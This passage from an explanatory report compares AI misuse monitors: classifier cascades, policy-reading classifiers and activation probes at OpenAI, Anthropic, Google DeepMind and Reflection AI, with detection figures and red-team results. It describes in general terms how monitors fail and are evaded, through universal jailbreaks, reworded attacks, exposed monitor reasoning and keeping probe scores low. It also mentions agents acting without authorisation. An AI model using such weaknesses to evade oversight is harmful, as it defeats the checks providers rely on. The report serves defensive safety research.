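OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage looks for a topic rather than harm. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety documentation for a product released in July 2025 that can browse the web and use other tools, describes the original version. A fast classifier decides whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model, which works through the problem in writing before answering, reads it more carefully. The system checks users' messages, calls to external tools and the model's final output.

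The second model sorts responses into three main categories. Biological weaponisation covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual use covers help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose could be to develop a vaccine. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work. The monitor is meant to block content in the first two categories and allow content in the third.

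A first stage that flags conversations by topic raises many false alarms, but these only lead to a second check. Recognising biology is also easy enough for a small, fast model. But the second model then has to read nearly all conversations about biology, however harmless. Anthropic's first stage instead tries to recognise harmful exchanges directly, which is harder for a small model but could leave the second stage less to read.

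OpenAI tested the two stages separately. It set the topic filter's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. On data resembling real traffic, the filter had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%, so about a quarter of what it passed on was not about biology. This wastes some computing power but does no other harm. The reasoning model missed about one in six of the harmful cases in its test (a recall of 83.8%), and more than a third of its flags were wrong (a precision of 64.7%).

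OpenAI deliberately made the second test difficult by including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use, all labelled by biology experts. Recall on more typical harmful requests should be higher, but precision in live traffic could easily be lower because harmful requests are much rarer there. Multiplying the two recall figures to get about 80% for the whole system would be a mistake, because OpenAI measured them on different data.

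Red-teaming the whole product gave a better idea of how its parts worked together. Sixteen people with relevant PhDs and earlier red-teaming experience made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says it either fixed these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all seven. OpenAI had let the institute read the monitor's policy and written reasoning, which gave it an advantage over ordinary users. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the product and found three ways past some of the safeguards, but none past all of them. It warned that the product relied so heavily on monitoring that the monitor could become a single point of failure.

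ChatGPT agent shows users a summary of its reasoning and a record of its actions as it works. OpenAI also acknowledged that some disallowed information could appear briefly there, even when the monitor blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought this information was unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

By September 2026 the monitor still had the same basic structure but covered chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The first tier combines an updated version of the older topic classifiers with newer ones that read the model's activations. A flag from any of them sends the content to the second tier, so the first tier misses fewer relevant conversations but the second tier has more to review. The second tier is a specially trained "safety reasoner". It blocks some dual-use help for the general public, such as troubleshooting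 experiments with respiratory viruses. Vetted researchers may be able to get this help through separate access programmes.

OpenAI reports that this reasoner performs about as well as the one it used for GPT-5.5. SecureBio found a clearer change when it tested the whole system. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the BioTIER prompts that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It answered 95.3% of the harmless prompts, down from 99%. The monitor may have contributed little to the improvement, because OpenAI had also trained the new model to refuse dangerous biology requests more reliably.

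A later test did separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the model's trained refusals. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided versions of the same model with different safeguards. An early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, whereas every version with the full production safeguards refused them all. The classifiers were most likely blocking these requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. This was only one type of request, but it illustrates why providers want both layers. The model's trained refusals had got worse between releases, and the classifiers made up for it until OpenAI fixed the model.

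### Classifiers that read the policy at run time

The Constitutional Classifiers learn their policy from training examples, so Anthropic has to generate new data and retrain them whenever the policy changes. A policy-reading classifier instead receives the policy as input along with the content to judge, and reasons about how the rules apply before giving a verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, and OpenAI describes the second tier of its monitor as similar to it. Because gpt-oss-safeguard is open-weight, any company can run it with its own policy.

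The main practical drawback is that the classifier takes more compute and time than one that only gives a score. It has to process the policy as well as the content, though caching can reduce this work, and then write out its reasoning before it reaches a verdict. Running it on every few words of a streaming answer, for millions of users at a time, would be difficult. It makes more sense as the second stage of a cascade, where OpenAI uses it, or for reviewing logs when nobody is waiting.

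Accuracy is also a limit, and OpenAI concedes that specially trained classifiers can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. For catastrophic misuse, the closest available evidence is the results for ChatGPT agent's reasoning monitor. They are only a rough guide, because that monitor was a different model, from 2025, and OpenAI tested it on deliberately hard cases. It missed about 16% of the harmful ones, even though OpenAI had developed the taxonomy with outside experts. A model that can read a detailed policy can evidently still miss some of the dangerous answers the policy describes.

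Publishing the classifier also affects its security. The UK AI Security Institute found it easier to identify weaknesses in OpenAI's monitor when OpenAI gave it access to the monitor's reasoning and policy. Anyone can see an open classifier's reasoning by running a copy. This helps independent researchers check how well the classifier works, but it also lets attackers study it without setting off alerts. A company that uses an open classifier can keep its policy secret, fine-tune its copy or combine it with other monitors, each of which makes the public version a less exact guide to the company's system.

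## Probes that read the model's internal activations

A probe is a very small classifier that takes as input the monitored model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model has already done much of the work of interpreting an exchange in order to answer, and a probe can reuse that work, whereas a text classifier has to start from the words alone. The model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes thousands of activations for every token, which reflect the earlier text as well as the token itself. If these activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless exchanges, a probe can learn to separate the two.

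Running a probe requires access to the model's activations. For a hosted model, only the provider has that access, so a company that builds a product on another firm's model has to use a text classifier instead. A probe also works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so the provider has to train another for each new model.

### From activations to a score

The simplest type is a linear probe, which computes a score p for each token:

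p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for the token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the total up or down. Training sets w and b. The expression w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives 0.5, and larger totals give scores closer to 1.

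Suppose a model had only three activations per token, the probe's weights were 0.5, −1 and 0.5, and b was −1.5. For a token with activations 2, −1 and 3, multiplying each activation by its weight gives 1, 1 and 1.5, which add up to 3.5. Adding b gives a raw score of 2, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.88. For a token with activations 1, 2 and 1, the raw score is −2.5 and the final score is about 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first token would raise an alert.

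Training sets contain a far larger share of harmful examples than real traffic does, so a probe score of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of exchanges with that score are harmful. The provider therefore has to choose the threshold by testing the probe on realistic data.

Real probes do the same arithmetic with much longer lists. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* joins the activations from every layer into one list. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the list has 188,416 activations. Each needs one multiplication and one addition, so the probe performs about 377,000 operations per token. The paper estimates that a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many. This comparison excludes the operations that compute the activations, which the model performs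 with or without a probe.

### Whole-exchange labels and token-by-token scores

A probe that checks a streamed answer must produce a score at every token, but each of its training examples has only one label for the whole exchange. This causes two problems, and Anthropic changed the training to deal with each.

Individual tokens sometimes get very high scores for no good reason, and a single score above the threshold is enough to stop an answer. Anthropic therefore averages the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens. If 15 of them score −3 and one scores +10, the average is about −2.2, which gives a final score of 0.10. Without averaging, the +10 token would have a final score of almost 1. If all 16 tokens score +2, the average is still +2, so the probe can still detect sustained evidence of harm. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well.

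In use, the system replaces this with a moving average that blends each new score into the previous average, so it needs to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

The other problem is that a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Two training examples might open with the same paragraph of ordinary chemistry before only one of them turns to making a weapon. The shared paragraph is then labelled "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other. Standard training penalises the probe for any confident answer on that paragraph, which pushes its score towards 0.5 even though the paragraph is harmless.

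Anthropic solves this by giving some tokens more weight than others when it calculates the training penalty. If z is a token's averaged raw score, its weight is proportional to e^(z/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Anthropic used τ = 1, so a token with z = 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with z = −3. Even in the harmful example, the probe can give the opening paragraph a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives high scores once the harmful part begins. In a harmless example, any confident "harmful" score receives most of the weight and produces a large penalty.

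To test these choices, Anthropic trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and ran them on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts it had not used in training. It set each monitor's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe trained without either change let the most attacks through, while each change reduced that number and using both reduced it the most. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read every layer, and the rate was higher for every probe that read fewer layers.

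The best probe stopped more attacks than the smaller of the two text classifiers from Anthropic's earlier cascade and nearly as many as the larger one. In research from 2025, Anthropic had found that linear probes performed only about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, and warned that it still needed to test them against attackers who adapt. The newer probe, however, flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did.

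### Why probes and text classifiers make different mistakes

Anthropic also tried averaging the raw scores of pairs of monitors. Combining the two text classifiers did modestly better than using either alone. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier stopped many more attacks, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. Anthropic chose the weights for these averages on the same data it used to report the results, which would make the combinations look slightly better than they are. However, equal weights did almost as well.

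Combining monitors helps most when they fail on different cases, so Anthropic compared how the monitors ranked the red-teamers' attempts from least to most suspicious. The two text classifiers' rankings were more similar to each other than the probe's ranking was to the larger classifier's. All three monitors were trained on the same kind of data, so the probe's ranking probably differed because it reads the model's activations instead of text.

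The paper doesn't identify the signals the probe picks up. One likely explanation is that a text classifier relies on its own understanding of an exchange, while a probe relies on the monitored model's. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that supports this in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained a probe on an open-weight model and tested it on harmful and harmless text in five encodings that the model couldn't read. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful exchange above a randomly chosen harmless one, was only about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. After they trained the model to read the encodings, the unchanged probe reached 98.85%, close to its 99.90% on plain text.

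This suggests that a probe and a small text classifier could complement each other. The classifier may miss a request that it can't follow but the larger model can, and the probe might catch it. If the larger model can't follow the request either, its activations will contain little for the probe to detect, but the model is also unlikely to give a useful answer. The classifier might also correct the probe's false alarms on science questions.

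### The final Constitutional Classifiers++ system

Anthropic's final system combines a linear probe with a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe, which takes less compute, scores every exchange as the model generates its answer. If the score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to the classifier. The final raw score is then 55% the probe's and 45% the classifier's.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real exchanges without blocking them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000. The text classifier therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges the probe sent it. Anthropic didn't report how many of the final flags were correct. The flag rate was slightly higher than the text-only cascade's 0.036%.

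The main improvement was a reduction in compute. The text-only cascade used roughly 130 units per 100 exchanges. By the same estimate, the new system uses about 16.5, because the probe adds almost no compute and the text classifier runs on only 5.5 of those exchanges, at 3 units each. This nearly eightfold reduction is close to the figure Anthropic reports. Compared with running a single exchange classifier on everything, the reduction was about fortyfold, though not all of it came from the probe.

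Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that worked on all eight questions. The vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which is not long for a determined group. The rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts is the lowest of Anthropic's four systems, but it rests on a single case. If the new system were exactly as robust as the text-only cascade, a result at least this good would still occur about half the time. Anthropic made the monitor much cheaper to run without an obvious loss of robustness, but it is unclear whether the monitor is also harder to beat.

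The first tier of OpenAI's misuse monitor for GPT-6 Astra also reads activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a separate internal system that starts with activation probes, then brings in a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. That system looks for OpenAI's own agents acting without authorisation rather than malicious users, but both systems presumably check activations first because doing so takes little compute.

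### Google DeepMind's probes and very long inputs

Anthropic shortened the exchanges in its probe experiments to at most 20,000 tokens. Users can send far more, for example when they ask a model to work on a large codebase. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short inputs can fail almost completely on long ones.

One team built probes that monitor Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from one layer near the middle of the model and check only the user's input. The team trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, including attack requests of under 10,000 tokens. It then tested them on attacks placed inside very long prompts and on harmless long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

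The simplest design gives every token a linear score and averages the scores over the whole prompt. It missed 99% of the long attacks because even very high scores on a short harmful request hardly change the average. For example, a request of 200 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up about 0.02% of the average.

Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms on long prompts. Every extra token is another chance for a high score, so a threshold chosen on short prompts will be too low for long ones. Kramár and colleagues tried a linear probe that takes the highest value of a moving average, a method from Anthropic's 2025 research. It missed fewer than 2% of the long attacks but flagged more than 13% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

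An attention probe learns a second set of weights for how much each token counts towards the average. This helps when the harmful part is a reasonable fraction of the text. In a very long prompt, however, the many unimportant tokens still outweigh the harmful ones, and the attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues developed two designs that did better. MultiMax runs several learned detectors over the prompt, takes the highest token score from each, and adds these scores together. The rolling attention probe, which they selected for further tests, calculates a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest average. A short harmful passage can stand out within its own run, but one odd token is less likely to raise an alert by itself.

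They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently found some similar to MultiMax. The table compares these designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received written instructions to classify each prompt, and with an attention probe that the team trained on long prompts.

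| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Weighted error on all tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average score | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
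| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training the attention probe on long prompts can also solve the problem. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't all fit in the memory of the processors used for training, and moving them in and out made training 22 times more expensive. A better-designed probe trained only on short examples got most of the same benefit.

The last column can understate the gap between the probes and the language model. To reflect how rare real attacks are, the team weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The rolling attention probe comes close to Gemini 2.5 Flash on this measure, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. A provider more worried about missed attacks might rank the two differently.

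### Consulting a language model when the probe is unsure

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model, using two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, and treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Only prompts with scores in between go to the language model. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second check. Google's system saves the computation needed to review the clearest cases, but if a harmless prompt scores above the upper threshold, nothing corrects the error.

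Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. In another comparison, a combined system beat Flash while using about a fiftieth of the compute. Flash is the stronger monitor, but it and the probe make different mistakes, and past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash replaced more of the probe's correct decisions than its wrong ones.

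The size of the gain is uncertain because the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, and because the team chose the best-performing thresholds using the test data. They think this did little harm because only one quantity varied, which is reasonable, but a new test set would give a more reliable figure.

The findings of Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, reports that both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have deployed cascades that begin with a probe. Kramár and colleagues confirm that Google has deployed probes but don't describe the rest of the deployed system.

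### False alarms from technical vocabulary

The extra false alarms on scientific questions in Anthropic's tests may come partly from how it trained the probe. Weighting the highest-scoring tokens lets the probe ignore a harmless opening, but also encourages the probe to rely on a few striking words. A biologist's question about a dangerous virus may contain many of the same words as a request for help spreading it. Anthropic had already included plenty of harmless science in the training data, so He and colleagues, including two of the lead researchers on Constitutional Classifiers++, changed how the probe combines its scores.

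The method keeps the 16-token averages, called windows. During training, it scores each exchange by averaging its eight highest-scoring windows. To be classified correctly, a harmful exchange needs high scores in several windows, and a harmless one needs a low average across its top eight.

A second change penalizes wide variation in the scores within the suspicious-looking parts of a harmless example, which discourages isolated spikes. The team didn't apply this penalty to harmful examples because they can contain several separate harmful passages with harmless text in between. Including harmful examples tended to make detection worse.

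With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless exchanges, the new probe's recall was 35.55% higher than that of strong earlier streaming probes. The older probes already had an AUROC of 97.40%, but AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag too much harmless traffic for any provider to use, so it can hide large differences at strict settings. Even 1% is high for a monitor that blocks answers by itself, because it would mean about 20 false alarms in every 2,000 harmless exchanges, whereas Anthropic's live system raised one flag of any kind per 2,000. A probe at this setting would make more sense as the first stage of a cascade.

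It is less clear how much each change contributed. In one set of chemistry tests, using the eight windows raised a score that emphasises low false-positive rates from 78.9% to 81.0%, and adding the penalty raised it to 81.7%. Results varied by more than two percentage points between training runs, so the penalty's 0.7-point gain could easily be chance. The published formula also lets windows overlap. Eight windows that end on neighbouring tokens cover only 23 tokens, and one extremely high-scoring token would raise the scores of all eight. The method may therefore require less widely spread evidence than its description suggests. Some of the gain may instead come from scoring each exchange once during training rather than at every token.

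He and colleagues found that a probe's performance also depends on which activations it reads. Probes usually read the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. Probes that read the separate contributions parts of each layer make to that total did better. On chemistry, the improvement was between 6.6 and 12 percentage points across three open-weight models, but the best part to read depended on the model and the subject. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compares two other approaches. Prompted probing gives the model written instructions about what to look for and then reads the resulting activations. It needs fewer training examples and works well on new data, but it takes extra computation each time it runs. When that is too much computation, the paper recommends a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that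 re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Probes that read these features did better than probes that read the raw activations.

Expert conversations remain a problem, and the scientists who have them are the users a provider would least like to block. He and colleagues report that their probe still performs worse in long professional discussions full of specialist terms, because sustained technical talk can produce the same steady pattern of high scores as sustained harmful intent.

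### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used fixed collections of attacks. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the monitor. Part of their evidence is a test in which another language model reworded known attack requests. The rolling attention probe missed 42% of the reworded requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

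The team called this test adaptive, but in its final form the attacking language model rewrote each request only once and got no feedback. An earlier version that allowed repeated attempts did not do significantly better. A more skilled or patient attacker might still succeed more often, so the two percentages are best read as results for a fairly simple attack. The gap between them also shows how much protection a provider loses by relying on the probe alone, especially since the monitoring language model never reads a prompt that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

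Anthropic's red-teaming is a better test of this, because people could change their approach after each failure. It found only one high-risk vulnerability, but that doesn't show that Anthropic solved the problem Google DeepMind couldn't, because Anthropic's system checked answers as well as inputs and always sent suspicious cases to a text classifier. The CBRN content it looked for is also easier to tell apart from everyday requests than cyberattack work is from ordinary programming.

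He and colleagues acknowledge that they, too, tested mainly against attackers who don't adapt to the monitor. Someone who knew how a probe combined its scores could try to keep the scores low throughout a conversation. They leave testing their method against this to future work.

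## Detecting malware and cyberattack work in coding sessions

Cyberattack work is hard to tell apart from ordinary programming because much of it is the same work. A program that tries thousands of passwords on a login page can show a company that its staff chose weak ones, or it can let a thief into their accounts. A security firm scanning a client's network for ways in may run the same commands as a criminal. The difference is whether the system's owner agreed and what the person will do with the results, and the code seldom shows either. A user can say they have permission, but a monitor usually can't check, and many honest testers won't think to mention it.

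Whether a model helps with security work can depend heavily on who is asking. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in testing, GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for defenders, responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login check. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5%. OpenAI handles these requests largely by vetting users, because reading a request more closely would not show whether the user is a defender or an attacker.

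### What malware scanners examine

Security companies have detected malicious software for decades, but their scanners examine finished files rather than coding sessions. A scanner can compare a file with known malware, take the program apart, or run it in isolation to see what it does. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on Project Ire, a Microsoft AI system that judges whether files are malicious. On a public set of Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware, it had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83, meaning that 98% of the drivers it flagged were malicious and it missed about one malicious driver in six.

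Other security products, which monitor what programs do on a computer, also have trouble inferring purpose. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* analyses data from the security company's Windows product and finds that AI coding agents trigger rules meant to detect human intruders. The agents install software, automate browsers and try one approach after another when something fails, and some of this looks just like an attack.

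A monitor on an AI model gets evidence earlier than a file scanner does. It can read the user's requests, any purpose the user mentions, and the code as the model writes it, often before anyone has run it. This gives the provider a chance to intervene before an attack starts. But the code may be spread over dozens of requests, so the monitor may never have a complete program to examine. It also can't track the code once it is on another machine. A file scanner's task is also easier, because hardly anyone wants a password-stealing program on their own computer, regardless of who wrote it or why.

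### How the Iris Cyber Probe works

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI describe the Iris Cyber Probe, which was built for this problem. It runs on Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter language model. Like the probes at Anthropic and Google, it scores every token as the model reads a request or writes a response. It also has a memory that lasts for the whole session, which a simple linear probe lacks.

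At each token, the probe takes 5,120 activations from one layer of Beam, and a small neural network condenses them into 64 numbers. A second network uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers, and the probe calculates its score from the memory. Each number in the memory changes according to a simple rule:

new value = (1 − g) × old value + g × proposed value

The network uses the current token to compute both the proposed value and g, which lies between 0 and 1. The closer g is to 1, the more the proposed value replaces the old one. If the old value is 0.8 and the proposed value stays at 0, about 0.29 remains after a hundred tokens with g at 0.01, but only 0.1 remains after three tokens with g at 0.5. The network learns during training which tokens should change the memory. In principle, the probe can then score a command to delete a database differently depending on what the user said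 about that database much earlier.

The probe has about 350,000 parameters and uses about 690,000 operations per token. Alfano and colleagues compared it with text monitors, including one that ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 uses about 208 billion operations for each new token it reads, roughly 300,000 times as many.

The probe slows the model down slightly. Alfano and colleagues measured this with Beam running on four processors for 64 simultaneous users, releasing each token only after the probe had scored it. With the probe sharing one of the four processors, Beam produced 4.8% less text, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own fifth processor cut the loss in output to 0.6%, the figure in the paper's abstract, but required a quarter more hardware.

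### Labelling each segment of a session

Reflection AI trained the probe on 52,387 sessions, with a median length of about 18,600 tokens. Just over half came from deployment and about a third from automated red-teaming, in which an AI system played a user trying to get Beam or another model to do something harmful. Two outside suppliers, Gray Swan and Handshake, provided the rest.

The red-teaming goals covered techniques from public catalogues of attackers' methods. Reflection AI's policy treats some techniques, such as developing patches, as always harmless, and others, such as spreading a worm or stealing passwords, as always harmful. It treats network scanning and penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) as harmful only when the purpose is malicious. The policy therefore still depends on purpose, which is the hardest fact to find in the text, but only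 for certain techniques.

The red-teamer's goal can't serve as the label for a whole session, because the model may refuse or a long session may contain one harmful request among hours of ordinary work. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each session into segments, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation, instead of using one label per exchange as Anthropic did. The training set has 1,041,072 labelled segments, 22% of them harmful.

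A language model labels each segment by answering a fixed set of policy questions, using only the conversation up to that point. Each answer determines the next question. If the model is unsure, it answers more specific questions or follows both possible paths. The segment gets a label only if every path leads to the same verdict. Unlabeled segments stay in the training data as context, but the probe doesn't learn from them directly.

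This rule is meant to keep doubtful cases out of the training data, but it seems to exclude very few. It left only 99 of about 117,000 requests and responses in the test data unlabelled. In *CyberDualEval*, pairs of human experts put the same item in the same risk band only about half the time. Choosing between several bands is harder than choosing between harmful and harmless, but with so few items left unlabelled, the labelling process has probably given firm labels to some cases that experts would dispute.

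The same process labelled the test set, so the probe's recall measures its agreement with the language model, which isn't quite the same as detecting real misuse. Alfano and colleagues plan to use better labels in future work.

### Results on the main test

The main test used 6,282 sessions that Reflection AI had kept out of training, 2,828 of which contained something harmful. Alfano and colleagues set each monitor's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a separate validation set, then repeated this with a 1% limit. A session counts as flagged if any of its segments is flagged. The table shows recall at both limits for the Iris probe, a simpler probe without memory, and three language models that received written policy instructions and scored each segment.

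| Monitor | Harmful segments caught (5% setting) | Harmful sessions caught (5% setting) | Harmful segments caught (1% setting) | Harmful sessions caught (1% setting) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 94.1% | 65.0% | 80.2% |
| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 92.7% | 50.3% | 75.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 92.6% | 27.7% | 64.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 90.7% | 36.8% | 73.3% |
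| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 85.8% | 13.9% | 40.1% |

At the 5% setting, the Iris probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, but they caught almost the same share of harmful sessions. At this setting, the probe is mainly better at locating the harm within a session. If a provider only wants a list of sessions to review, the probe offers little over Kimi K3 except a much lower running cost.

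The probe has a clearer lead at the 1% setting, but it still missed more than a third of harmful segments and a fifth of harmful sessions there. Providers would probably need to use an even stricter setting before letting a monitor interrupt people's work. Anthropic's live system for CBRN content, for example, flagged 0.05% of all exchanges.

The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on about a million examples labelled by the same process as the test set, while the language models were general-purpose systems given a written policy and no special training. A Kimi K3 monitor fine-tuned on the same examples might do considerably better. Kimi K3 was also at a small disadvantage at the 1% setting because it gives whole-number scores, so many segments tie. The closest available threshold flagged only 23 of the 3,846 harmless validation sessions, compared with 38 for the probe.

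### Results on other kinds of traffic

Alfano and colleagues kept the thresholds from the 5% setting fixed and measured the probe's performance on each data source separately. They also ran the probe on SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions.

| Source | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-chat (harmless sessions only) | n/a | 0.56% |
| Automated red-teaming | 97.8% | 2.48% |
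| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.93% |
| Handshake | 98.1% | 9.64% |
| Gray Swan | 89.8% | 19.30% |

The false-positive rate varies more than thirtyfold, so "the 5% setting" describes the validation data and doesn't predict the rate for a particular group of users. The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain. Its standard error is 8.57 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 36%. The deployment result is more concerning because that data contains far more sessions and should be closer to real use. At the 1% setting, the probe caught only about 73% of the harmful sessions there, compared with 92% of those from automated red-teaming.

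Another experiment shows that synthetic data alone is poor training data for this kind of monitor. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of the probe only on red-teaming sessions and another on a mixture from all sources, with about the same number of segments. They scored both on a measure of accuracy at low false-positive rates, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On deployment and supplier data, the red-teaming version scored 0.698 and the mixed version 0.836. On new red-teaming sessions, the mixed version scored only 0.007 lower than the other. A company that tested its monitor only on sessions from its own red-teaming system could therefore badly overestimate how well the monitor would work with customers.

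On SWE-chat, the probe flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless sessions, or about one in 180. This is much better than its results on security-related data, but it could still annoy many programmers on a service that handles millions of sessions. Kimi K3 flagged only one of the harmless sessions, but it read completed sessions and gave each a single score where possible, while the probe had to score every token as it arrived.

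The text monitors also did better on isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare. Alfano and colleagues tested this with 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless security questions from CyberSecEval, Meta's set of cybersecurity tests. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and Kimi K3 caught 57.6%, but the probe flagged 15 of the harmless questions and Kimi K3 flagged only one. Across false-positive rates below 10%, the three language models did slightly better than the probe. This is a good reason to have a text classifier check the probe's alerts, as Anthropic's cascade does, even though Alfano and colleagues set out to build a probe accurate enough to work without one.

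### Long sessions and the harmful step

Coding assistants used to complete a few lines at a time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), models can now work on their own for hours or even days. A monitor that checks every step of such a session has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each step of a harmless session, independently of the others, it would flag about 1% of ten-step sessions and 18% of 200-step sessions. The Iris probe's results show the same effect. At the 5% setting, it flagged only 0.80% of the segments in entirely harmless sessions, but it flagged at least one segment in 5.44% of those sessions. A false alarm may also disrupt the user more in a long session, because it can interrupt hours of unfinished work.

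Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs can miss attacks in very long ones. In the red-teaming data, the Iris probe and the text monitors all became less accurate as the amount of earlier text increased, though the probe was more accurate than the monitors at every length. Length may not be the only cause, because later parts of sessions also differ in content. Only 29 sessions had segments with at least 128,000 tokens before them, so the results for the longest sessions are imprecise.

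A provider that knows which step in a coding session was harmful can block that one command and let the rest of the work continue. If it knows only that something in a four-hour session was wrong, it has to close the session or ask someone to search through it. Identifying the step also lets the provider show the user the model's refusal, which a monitor might otherwise block because of the harmful request that came before it.

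Labelling segments made probes much better at picking out harmful requests and responses. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of probes with the same design, one on segment labels and the other on a single label per session. In one pair, the probe trained on segment labels scored 0.900 on harmful requests, on the same scale as before, while the other scored 0.641. For harmful responses, the scores were 0.863 and 0.614. But the probe trained on session labels was slightly better at picking out harmful sessions, with 0.958 against 0.947. Labelling segments is therefore worth the extra work mainly for a provider that intends to act during the session.

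In 56% of the harmful test sessions, the Iris probe's first alert came during the first harmful segment, and in 10% it came earlier. In 28% it came only after that segment had ended, and in 6% there was no alert. If the first harmful segment contained a damaging command, an alert after it ended might help an investigator but would not prevent the damage.

The probe also flagged 21% of the segments labeled harmless in sessions that contained harm elsewhere. In some of these, it may have kept reacting to an earlier harmful request. But when Alfano and colleagues read the flagged segments, many appeared to be harmful, so the labels may have been wrong. If so, the probe is more precise than its results suggest, but other results from the test set are also less reliable.

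### A replay of recorded attacks

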